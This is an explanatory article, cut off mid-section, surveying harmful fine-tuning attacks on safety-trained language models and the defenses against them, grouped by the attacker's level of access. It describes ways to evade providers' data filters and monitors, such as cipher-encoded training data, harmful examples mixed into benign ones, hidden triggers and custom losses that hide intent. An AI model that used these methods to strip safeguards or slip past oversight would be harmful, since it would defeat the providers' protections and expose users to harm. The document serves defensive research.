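# Which Harmful Fine-Tuning Attackers Each Family of Defenses Leaves Out

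## Who controls what when a model is fine-tuned

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests or gain a harmful ability. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for phishing emails. Many also let customers train the models further on their own examples, and some publish their models so that anyone can. From 2023 on, several research groups showed that this further training can remove the refusals, sometimes with only a few harmful examples.

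Five families of defenses oppose harmful fine-tuning. Data moderation screens the training examples, regularization constrains the training run, and post-hoc realignment repairs the model afterwards. Immunization prepares the model before release so that harmful training fails or takes longer, and tamper-resistant safeguards survive whatever a holder of the model does to it. Each family depends on the attacker lacking some power. Filtering the training data is useless if the defender never handles the data, and so is repairing the model after training if the attacker already has the trained model. Researchers record these assumptions in a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, access and resources, and of what the defender controls.

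### Weights, losses and adapters

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which determine how probable the model makes each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For training on example answers the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, the manual of a commercial training service, gives it as

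$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the tokens of the example answers, and $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability the model gives them. If the model already finds the example answers likely, the loss is near zero. If it finds them unlikely, the loss is large.

The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. A gradient step moves all the weights a little the opposite way:

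$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each parameter update, though optimizers used in practice refine this rule. A training run repeats the update over small batches of examples, usually passing through the whole dataset several times. Each full pass is an epoch. Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, which are settings of the run other than the data and the objective. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure for a shorter time on a model that has already been through its main training. The procedure is the same whether the example answers are helpful or dangerous.

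A model can be trained on its own answers as well as on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the "training objective" is the quantity that the run minimizes or maximizes, which may be a loss or a reward.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter consists of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and Thinking Machines gives the formula for folding them back into the model after training:

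$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, which is less than one percent. After merging, the result is an ordinary model with no separate adapter. The experiments below used LoRA, and even this small change was enough to do damage.

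### Why a little further training undoes refusals

In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how harmful fine-tuning data affects a model. They started with the version of Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, that had no safety training, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers until the loss was almost zero. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a harmless task, labeling the sentiment of sentences, and replaced a varying share of these with harmful examples. The larger the harmful share, the more often the tuned model gave harmful answers. Its accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would have missed the increase in harmful answers.

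The model's loss on the original safety examples rose, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey as forgetting. Its loss on harmful examples fell, even on those that were not in the training data. This generalization makes small harmful datasets effective, because the model becomes willing to comply with requests well beyond those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a model absorbs harmful material during its main training and that safety training only covers it up. They also found that the model's internal representations of the safety prompts drifted further from their starting point as the harmful share of the data grew. Because drift and harm rose together, they claim only that drift is a plausible cause.

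Safety training on 1,000 examples is light by commercial standards, but the evidence so far suggests that more extensive training would not withstand attack either. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on models whose weights are public, tested nine kinds of attack on 21 such models, including Llama models with substantial safety training. For every model, at least one attack produced a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

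### Five levels of access

An attacker's options depend on who supplies the data, who sets the hyperparameters, who chooses the objective, and who ends up with the trained weights.

| Access level | Data | Hyperparameters | Objective | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only access | User | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Configurable hosted access | User | User sets some | Provider, though the user may supply a grader | Provider |
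| User-written hosted training | User | User | User | Provider, unless the service allows downloads |
| Partly locked weights | User | User, for the open components | User, for the open components | User, with some components meant to stay fixed |
| Full weight access | User | User | User | User |

Pure data-only access is hard to find among the large services. The nearest thing is a customer who leaves every setting on automatic.

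OpenAI's service is configurable hosted access. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, a customer uploads a file of examples and picks one of three methods: supervised training on example answers, reinforcement, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The customer can set the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate, or leave them on automatic. With DPO, the customer can also set beta, the weight of a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. For reinforcement, the customer supplies the grader, which can be their own Python script. The customer therefore controls a good part of the objective by deciding what earns a reward, though OpenAI still determines how rewards change the weights. When training ends, OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer a name for calling the tuned model.

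OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations new to the service. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start new jobs. Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027.

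Google's fine-tuning service for its Gemini models is narrower. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three settings: the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier. It recommends leaving them alone on the first run. Users cannot choose the training objective within this method. They reach the tuned model by sending prompts to an endpoint, an address on Google's servers.

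Thinking Machines, the company founded by Mira Murati, sells something quite different. On its service, Tinker, the user writes the training loop, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker* promises "full control over the training loop and all the algorithmic details". The company's machines do the heavy computation. Users who find the built-in losses too limiting can write their own, and the way this works has consequences for oversight. As Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains, the user's loss function never goes to the server. The server computes the log-probability $\ell_i$ of each token and returns these numbers. The user's machine computes the loss $L$ from them, along with the derivatives $g_i = \partial L/\partial \ell_i$, and sends the derivatives back. The server then takes the gradient of a stand-in loss,

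$$S(\theta) = \sum_i g_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

with the $g_i$ held constant. By the chain rule $\nabla S = \sum_i g_i \nabla \ell_i = \nabla L$, so the stand-in yields exactly the gradient of the user's own loss, at about one and a half times the usual computation.

So the company's servers receive text and a list of coefficients. A filter could still read the text, but that wouldn't settle what the training is for, because the same text can make an answer more or less likely depending on the coefficients. In supervised training with a fixed loss, reading the text more or less does settle it. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor what customers do, by automated or manual review, but has no obligation to.

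Unlike the usual hosted service, Tinker also lets customers export trained weights for use elsewhere, as Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes. A customer can therefore end up with full access to the trained model's weights, and a repair that the company made only to the models it serves would not reach the downloaded copy. This makes Tinker a poor example of a provider keeping the weights, though it is still a good example of user-written training. It is no longer the only service of its kind, since Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a training service that also accepts an arbitrary Python function as the loss.

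Partly locked weights are the least familiar of the five levels, and none of these services offers them. The user receives a model to run and train, but a mechanism is supposed to keep some components fixed. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) points to cryptographic schemes that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. The lock is the defender's only control, so an attacker who breaks it has full access to the weights.

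When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can get full access to them without breaking in. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the complete weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on the same day that Tinker customers could begin to fine-tune Inkling. Attackers can therefore reach the same model at two levels of access, and a defense built into Tinker would not stop someone who downloads Inkling and trains it on rented hardware. Thinking Machines keeps some legal control through its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which binds anyone who downloads the weights and extends to modified versions. A contract may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it has no effect on the training itself.

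### The attacker in the survey and the customer in the documentation

Much of the research assumes a weaker attacker than these services allow. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, users control only the data they upload, not the training process or its hyperparameters. A share $p$ of the uploaded examples is harmful, so $p = 0$ is ordinary, benign fine-tuning. The provider fully controls safety training, fine-tuning and deployment. The survey also assumes the provider has safe answers to harmful questions, as well as harmful answers that differ from the attacker's, to use in building defenses.

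That is data-only access. Ordinary customers of OpenAI or Google have more control, since both companies let them set the number of epochs and scale the learning rate. This matters because a small learning rate is itself a safeguard. In the survey's experiments, Huang and colleagues chose a small learning rate for fine-tuning partly because it kept the harmful score from rising much, and they remark that this makes a small learning rate attractive to a mainstream provider. Once customers can multiply the learning rate, the strength of this safeguard depends on the limit the provider puts on the multiplier.

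The survey's deliberate attacker also has an unusual motive. This user uploads harmful data "to frame the service providers", who face the legal consequences because the harmful answers come from their own servers. Such an attacker has to stay on the hosted service. Rosati and colleagues consider attackers who simply want to use the model for harm or crime, and someone with that goal will take whichever route is easiest. They therefore include both an attacker who can reach the model only through a fine-tuning service and one who has complete access, through an open release or theft, and can change the architecture and the loss at will.

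They also make the attacker's spending explicit. The attacker has a dataset $D$ of prompts, each paired with the harmful response the attacker wants, and trains the released model on it. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ training steps and $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t)$ for the average loss on that dataset. The attacker looks for the step at which this loss is lowest,

$$t^* = \arg\min_{0 \le t \le T} \mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t),$$

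and uses the weights $\theta_{t^*}$. Here $T$ is the largest number of steps the attacker can pay for. This $T$ is the core of the attack budget, which also covers data and computing power. Rosati and colleagues assume a budget well short of training a model from scratch, because an attacker who could afford that would have no need of anybody's safety-trained model.

### What attackers want, and users who want nothing of the kind

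Attackers differ in aim as well as access. Some want to remove refusals so that the model will output information it already contains. Some want to recover knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data or trained the model to forget. Others want to teach the model a harmful ability it never had. Some want to hide the harmful behavior behind a trigger, so that the tuned model behaves well and passes inspection unless the prompt contains a particular word or phrase.

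One defense is unlikely to do equally well against all four attacks, and researchers rarely test against all four. Rosati and colleagues treat removing safeguards and learning a new harmful task as one problem, since the formula above fits both, but they class hidden triggers as a separate kind of attack that takes place before release. Hossain and colleagues include triggers among their attacks and note that customers of closed services can get past the provider's data moderation by using triggers or by mixing a little harmful data into a lot of innocent data. Hosted attackers in particular need this kind of stealth, because someone training on their own machine has nobody to hide from. These works give the least attention to recovering removed knowledge. Hossain and colleagues mention safeguards based on a model's ignorance but then concentrate on refusals.

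Many people who damage a model's safeguards do so by accident. Huang and colleagues consider this more common than deliberate attack. For example, a business might collect customer conversations, fail to notice that some are harmful, and upload them all. Several studies cited in their survey report that entirely harmless data can also do damage, though the survey's own run on pure sentiment data barely changed the harmful score. The effect presumably depends on the data. Hossain and colleagues also distinguish accidental from malicious tampering, and they test both harmless and harmful datasets.

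Whether a user causes harm by accident or on purpose changes what a defense has to do. An accidental user does not search for the most harmful settings or try again after a failure and, above all, has every reason to cooperate. If a developer publishes a model with a training script that preserves its refusals, a careful company will run the script even though nobody can force it to, but a malicious user with the same weights will delete it. A defense can therefore help prevent accidental harm when users have full access to the weights, yet offer no protection against attackers with that access.

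### Counting harmful answers

Nearly every result in this field depends on a harmful score, a measure of how often or how fully a model complies with harmful test prompts. Papers define it differently, so a score of 0.3 in one paper is not equivalent to 30 percent in another. Huang and colleagues use an automatic classifier that marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The classifier could mark a vague, useless answer to a dangerous question as harmful, while StrongREJECT would give it a very low score. Even graded measures agree only in part. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other safety benchmarks.

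Rosati and colleagues also let the defender decide how much harm is too much, but they recommend setting the threshold at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. They mention a looser standard, under which the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but say they would not count meeting it as an actual defense. Many methods could meet the looser standard and still allow a good deal of harm.

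An attack can also score high on compliance without succeeding, because training can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but can't carry any of them out. Hossain and colleagues therefore disregard attacks that reduce the model's general performance by more than a tenth.

### How a defense comes to leave an attacker out

People who propose a defense, or a framework for judging defenses, sometimes exclude certain attacks. Rosati and colleagues limit their framework to supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out reinforcement learning attacks and direct editing of a model's weights. A defense designed within that framework might also stop the excluded attacks, but that would have to be tested. The reinforcement learning case matters in practice because OpenAI's reference lists reinforcement as one of three fine-tuning methods available to customers.

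In other cases the mechanism cannot operate, so there is nothing to test. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning presuppose central control over the process, so no one can apply them once people copy and adapt a model without oversight. More computing power for the defender or a better algorithm would not help. When attackers have full access to the weights, only a defense built in before the model leaves the developer could work.

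Both of these differ from a defense failing against an attacker it was supposed to stop. To tell the cases apart, it helps to distinguish a defense's claimed scope, the attackers its developers say it stops, from its tested scope, the attackers they ran it against. Claimed scope tends to be wider. Researchers may claim to protect open models in general after testing only a handful of attacks at one learning rate. Comparing papers does not make up for the missing tests either. Hossain and colleagues compared the evaluations of four well-known defenses and found that no two shared a safety measure.

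Test results also depend on who runs the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial training, while the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An outside tester has no stake in the defense and looks for settings that break it, as a real attacker would.

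A test against a powerful attacker also does not automatically cover weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues ran attacks originally meant to evade a provider's filters, but used purely harmful data because someone who holds the weights has no filter to evade. Those runs are a hard test of safeguards inside the model, but they provide no evidence on whether a filter would have caught the disguised version that a hosted service would face.

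## Data moderation before training

Data moderation is already in commercial use. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google began filtering the data submitted to their fine-tuning services after the first attacks of 2023.

The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider runs each one through a moderation classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful text. The provider flags examples that score above a threshold. It can then delete them and train on the rest, or refuse the whole job if there are too many. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes refusing the job as the current practice. A provider can add this filter without changing its training code, so it can combine the filter with other defenses.

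A lower threshold catches more harmful examples but also deletes more harmless ones, which the customer presumably wanted in the training data.

### How much gets past a classifier

Huang and colleagues tested the moderation model released with BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labeled harmful or harmless. The model missed 7.71 percent of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64 percent of the harmless ones.

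Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are harmful. At these rates, the filter removes about 923 of the harmful examples and misses about 77. It also removes about 328 of the 9,000 harmless examples, roughly a quarter of everything it deletes. Training then runs on about 8,750 examples, and the harmful share falls from 10 percent to just under 1 percent. An honest customer with 10,000 harmless examples would lose about 364 of them, so a provider with this classifier can't refuse every job that contains a flagged example without turning away nearly all customers with large datasets.

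It is unclear whether 77 harmful examples are enough to do damage. *Shadow Alignment*, an October 2023 study of one of the earliest attacks in Huang and colleagues' survey, found that 100 malicious examples could undo a model's safety training. That is close to 77, but the comparison is only a rough guide. The study changed all the weights of the models of its day, whereas many services train only a small adapter. The 77 examples are also mixed with thousands of harmless ones, and each may do less harm than the average of the original 1,000 because they are the ones the classifier rated least harmful. However, the 7.71 percent miss rate comes from a public dataset that nobody wrote to evade a filter, and the rate could be much higher for a determined attacker's data.

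In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter for Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples and varied how many were harmful. With no harmful examples, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 1.3 percent of the test prompts. The rate rose to 21.9 percent with 50 harmful examples and 33.7 percent with 100. They tested no nonzero share below 5 percent, so these results don't show how much damage remains when a filter has brought the share below 1 percent.

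### SAFT: the shape of the dataset

A moderation classifier judges each example by itself, using whatever notion of harm it learned in training. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a filter called SAFT that compares the examples in a dataset with one another instead. It uses embeddings, the vectors of internal activations that the language model computes for each example. Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the embedding of example $i$ after subtracting the average over the dataset. SAFT finds the direction along which the examples spread out most and scores each one by how far it lies along that direction:

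$$\mathbf{v}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1} \sum_i \langle \mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle^2, \qquad s_i = \langle \mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{v}_1\rangle^2$$

The method removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. It depends on harmful examples lying far from the center of the dataset. Choi and colleagues used only 100 labeled examples to set the threshold and to choose how many directions like $\mathbf{v}_1$ to use. The formula has no term for harm, so if a dataset varies mostly by language or topic, $\mathbf{v}_1$ will presumably capture that variation.

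SAFT was only moderately accurate in the experiments. In a dataset of 3,000 examples with 900 harmful ones, it caught 59 percent of the harmful examples, and 54 percent of the examples it flagged were harmful. It therefore removed about 530 harmful examples and 450 harmless ones, and missed about 370 harmful ones. Filtering still helped when a quarter of the data was harmful, lowering the fine-tuned Llama-2 model's harmful score from 39.9 to 28.8 percent, while deleting the same number of examples at random lowered it only to 37.9. The advantage was much smaller on a second dataset, whose harmful share was unknown, where the score was 14.8 percent with SAFT and 16.3 with random deletion.

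Choi and colleagues also simulated a classifier that makes no mistakes, using the BeaverTails labels to remove every example labeled harmful from a dataset that was 30 percent harmful. This lowered the harmful score only from 40.9 to 32.0 percent, while SAFT lowered it to 29.6. Their explanation is that some examples labeled harmless also weaken safeguards, and that SAFT removes some of these too. *DataShield* (2026) targets such examples. It estimates a "compliance direction" inside the model, measures how far each training example would shift the model along it, and removes those with the largest effect before training.

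*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) casts some doubt on how much any method of this kind can achieve. It searched weights and activations for directions or subspaces that capture only safety, and found none. Activations for harmful and helpful prompts overlapped. That fits SAFT's middling detection rate, although a filter can be useful without separating the two groups cleanly.

### SEAL: ranking examples by their effect

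Another approach is to ask what an example does to the model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, start from the observation that fitting some training examples makes the model worse at fitting safe ones. Their method gives each of the customer's $N$ examples a weight $\sigma_j(\omega)$ and looks for the weights that leave the trained model with the lowest loss on a separate set of $M$ safe examples:

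$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); z^{\text{safe}}_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_j)$$

The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on weighted examples, and the outer problem is to adjust the examples' weights. Solving the inner problem again after every adjustment would take far too much compute, so SEAL trains two copies of the model at once, one on both the safe data and the customer's data and the other on the customer's data alone. If the first copy fits an example much worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and SEAL lowers its rank. A version that needs less compute drops the second copy and assumes that its loss would be close to zero. The provider then keeps the top-ranked share of the examples and fine-tunes the model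 on them as usual.

In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept the top 80 percent. GPT-4 judged answers to a set of harmful prompts and preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B model to one trained on all the data 69 percent of the time. A model trained on a random 80 percent of the data won 56 percent of the time against the same full-data model. These win rates are relative to another damaged model, so they are weak evidence of how often the SEAL model still complies with harmful requests.

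The 80 percent setting also nearly matches the share of ordinary instructions in the data, which a real provider would not know. Shen and colleagues found that safety held up when they kept anything from 20 to 80 percent of the data. At the lower end, though, the ranking itself contributed little to safety, because training on less of a bad dataset already helps a good deal. On a second model, keeping a random 20 percent improved safety by 15.2 points, while keeping SEAL's top 20 percent improved it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on which small model did the ranking. SEAL did perform somewhat better on the customer's task at that setting.

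Ranking also takes a lot of compute. It took 14 to 20 hours on hardware that could fine-tune the model on the full dataset in 16 hours, although the provider can reuse the ranking whenever it trains on the same data. On a dataset of harmless examples, the average benefit over ordinary fine-tuning was about 1.5 points.

### BDS: weights that change during training

SAFT and SEAL both end with a yes-or-no decision about each example. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which Hu and colleagues developed, keeps all the examples but changes how much each one counts as training goes on. The model trains on the customer's data and on a set of harmful questions with safe answers at the same time. Because the safe answers pull it toward refusing, harmful examples in the customer's data remain hard to fit and their loss stays high. BDS uses this as its signal. Write $\ell_i$ for the current loss on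 example $i$ and $\sigma_i$ for its weight, with all the weights adding up to one. Leaving out constants, the score $w_i$ behind each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i \propto -\sigma_i \Big( \ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k \Big)$$

so an example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. The method is Bayesian in that it treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution given both datasets. It samples from that distribution by adding a little random noise to each update.

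BDS has the best results of the three. When 100 of 1,000 examples were harmful, it lowered the harmful score from 33.7 to 1.2 percent and slightly improved accuracy on the customer's task. Even when every example in the upload was harmful, the score was only 1.8 percent. The safety examples must account for much of that last result, because the weights are relative and can't all fall at once. But safety examples alone are probably not enough for mixed data. Lisa, a defense that mixes in safety examples without weighting the customer's, scored 23.7 percent where BDS scored 1.2.

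Unlike a filter, BDS also requires the provider to control the training loop and run its safety data through it for every job, which puts BDS on the border between moderation and regularization. Hu and colleagues tested it on harmful data unlike its safety examples and on data that changes the model's persona, and the scores were around 1 percent. They argue that harmful data will show a high loss whatever the attacker's strategy, but this is still a conjecture for data that hides its purpose.

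### When the examples look innocent

All these forms of moderation assume that the provider sees the data, that harm is visible in it, and that the attacker has no other way to train the same model. Providers of hosted services do see the data, but anyone can download the weights of a model like Inkling and train it elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about whether harm is visible in the training data. *Surgery* (2026), a defense for the same kind of hosted service, assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. On a service where users write their own loss function, the text alone doesn't determine what the model will learn. Judging examples one at a time also has a known limit, because a dataset can undo a model's safeguards even if no single example in it looks harmful. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* and *Defending Against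 Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both document this problem. An and colleagues respond by moving the defense into the training run. Others still rely on inspection, but they inspect the whole dataset and the finished model.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a language-model agent the dataset, the original model and the tuned model. The agent looks for signs of a particular kind of attack in the dataset, then questions the tuned model in ways that would reveal that attack. It detects 50 percent of attacks when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless jobs. The paper acknowledges that attackers can still often evade it. False alarms would also be a problem. If one job in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch 50 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so about 95 percent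 of the jobs it flagged would be harmless. It might work better for choosing which jobs a person should review.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which tests defenses against harmful data written in a code that the model learns during fine-tuning. The researchers tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on encoded harmful data and some on ordinary tasks such as answering questions about proteins. They then compared several monitors that check the prompts people send to the tuned model. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught at most 0.2 percent of the harmful prompts in any code. A separate language model told to watch for codes did much better, but it caught only 46 percent for one code.

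The best monitor was a probe, a linear classifier that uses the tuned model's activations to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. The model has to decode an encoded question to answer it, and the probe can detect traces of this in the activations even if the text looks innocent. It caught over 99 percent of encoded harmful prompts on average and 96.8 percent for the code it handled worst, which was not among those used to train it. This is far better than SAFT's detection rate, but the two methods are not direct competitors. The researchers trained the probe on labeled examples that included several codes, and a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes. They did not test attackers who know about the probe and train the model to evade it, though real attackers would have good reason to try this.

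CIFR assumes a somewhat stronger attacker than the usual data-only one, since the user can also set the learning rate and the number of epochs. The provider still keeps the weights, which is necessary because the probe has to run alongside the model on every prompt.

### Nothing to inspect after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't screen uploaded data, refuse fine-tuning jobs, or audit tuned models on other people's computers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) adopts a similar restriction by choice. Its defender runs a hosted service but acts only before any customer data arrives, never sees that data, and doesn't know what share of it is harmful. The developer of an open model can't avoid these conditions and can filter only the data used to train the model before release.

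Well-meaning users of an open model can still filter their own data. Shen and colleagues intend SEAL partly for people whose datasets are too large to check by hand.

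## Regularization during the user's training run

A provider can also leave harmful examples in the training data and change how the model learns from them. Regularization adds a constraint or an extra term to a training run to limit what the model learns. As a defense, it is meant to keep the model close to its safe behavior while the model learns the customer's task. The provider must control the run but doesn't have to decide which examples to delete.

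### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how a penalty works. The safe model is at $w = 0$. The user's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$, so the user's data pulls the weight toward 4. The provider adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the safe model, and training minimizes the sum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,w^2$$

Setting the derivative, $(w-4) + \rho w$, to zero gives $w^* = 4/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 3$, training ends at $w = 1$. If someone deletes the penalty, it ends at $w = 4$.

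The arithmetic is the same whether the data is harmful or comes from an honest customer. At $w = 1$ the user's loss is 4.5, compared with 8 before training and 0 without the penalty, so an honest customer gets less than half of the possible improvement. The penalty also leaves no lasting protection in the model. Someone who starts from $w = 1$ and trains on the user's loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, reaches $w = 2.95$ after ten steps.

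### Holding the first few tokens in place

For a real model, the penalty can apply to changes in the weights or in the outputs. Constrained fine-tuning, one of the methods in Huang and colleagues' survey, penalizes changes in the outputs and puts most of the penalty on the first few tokens of each answer. Those tokens matter most for refusals, since an answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. One simple way to write such a penalty is

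$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \sum_t \beta_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the safe model, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The coefficients $\beta_t$ are large for the first few tokens and small afterwards, which leaves the model fairly free to learn the rest of the answer.

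Constrained fine-tuning penalizes changes to a response's opening tokens, which leaves little room to learn a task whose whole answer is only one or two tokens long. In *Surgery*'s tests on Llama3-8B with 10 percent harmful data, it lowered accuracy on two tasks with single-label answers, from 94.5 to 87.8 percent on sentiment and from 90.3 to 84.1 percent on news topics. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems with longer answers, accuracy rose slightly, from 64.7 to 67.6 percent. The tasks probably differ in more than answer length, but this pattern is what one would expect from a penalty on opening tokens.

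The safety benefit was moderate. The harmful score fell from 27.6 to 17.6 percent on the math task and only from 34.2 to 29.3 percent on the sentiment task. Huang and colleagues also describe an attack that trains the model to refuse first and then comply. A penalty concentrated on the opening of the response would presumably do little against it.

### Adding safety examples

SafeInstr, one of the earliest defenses of this kind, adds harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data. If the customer supplies $n$ examples and the provider adds $m$, then training on the mixture amounts to minimizing

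$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{m}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

where each loss is an average over its own examples. The ratio $m/n$ therefore does the job of $\rho$, and a customer who uploads more data reduces it.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeInstr with 100 safety examples and 1,000 user examples on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion weights. With 50 harmful examples in the upload, the tuned model's harmful score was 3.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent without a defense. The score rose to 16.7 percent with 100 harmful examples (51.0 percent without a defense) and to 37.5 percent with 250 (53.8 percent without a defense). SafeInstr worked well while the safety examples outnumbered the harmful ones, but lost much of its effect once they did not.

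A provider could add safety examples in proportion to the size of each upload, but the extra computation would grow with it. Huang and colleagues give this as the motivation for Lisa, which alternates between rounds of training on the customer's data and rounds on safety data. Each round minimizes its own loss plus a proximal term, a penalty on moving away from a recent point:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

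Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, describe this term as a limit on drift from the model's previous state. The anchor $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ therefore moves during training, unlike the fixed safe model in the one-weight example. With $\rho = 3$ and rounds on the user's data alone, the weight would go to 1, then 1.75, then 2.31, and eventually approach 4, so the proximal term alone only slows the drift. If the user's rounds alternate with rounds on a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, the weight instead settles into alternating between about 1.7 and 2.3.

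Published results for Lisa vary widely. In Yi and colleagues' tests, its harmful score rose from 13.1 to 44.5 percent as the harmful share of the data went from 5 to 25 percent. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same range on Llama-2-7B with the math task, and the score rose only from 3.1 to 8.2 percent. The two studies used different models, tasks and classifiers for judging answers, so Lisa's failure in one setup is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

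### Freezing and projecting weights

If particular weights produce the model's refusals, the provider could freeze them and let the customer train the rest. Huang and colleagues report that an early study tried this and found that it didn't reliably prevent the damage. The study conjectured that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights. Later studies had more success by freezing different weights or layers.

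SaLoRA restricts the adapter instead. It uses a fixed safety module to project the adapter's output away from the directions that carry the model's safe behavior. For one weight matrix $W$ with adapter matrices $B$ and $A$, and leaving out the scaling constant, the idea is

$$h = Wx + (I - UU^\top)\,BAx$$

where $x$ is the input to this part of the model, $h$ is its output, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. Multiplying both sides by $U^\top$ removes the adapter from the equation and leaves $U^\top h = U^\top Wx$. No values of $A$ and $B$ can change the output along the protected directions, as long as the input stays the same.

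But the input may change, because it comes from earlier layers with adapters of their own, so training can still influence the protected directions indirectly. The method also needs directions that mostly carry safety, and the study mentioned earlier looked for directions or subspaces specific to safety and found none. Protecting directions that also serve ordinary tasks would restrict honest customers too. The only attack that Huang and colleagues list for SaLoRA's evaluation is training on Alpaca, a harmless collection of instructions, so the evaluation covers only accidental damage.

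### Changing the gradients

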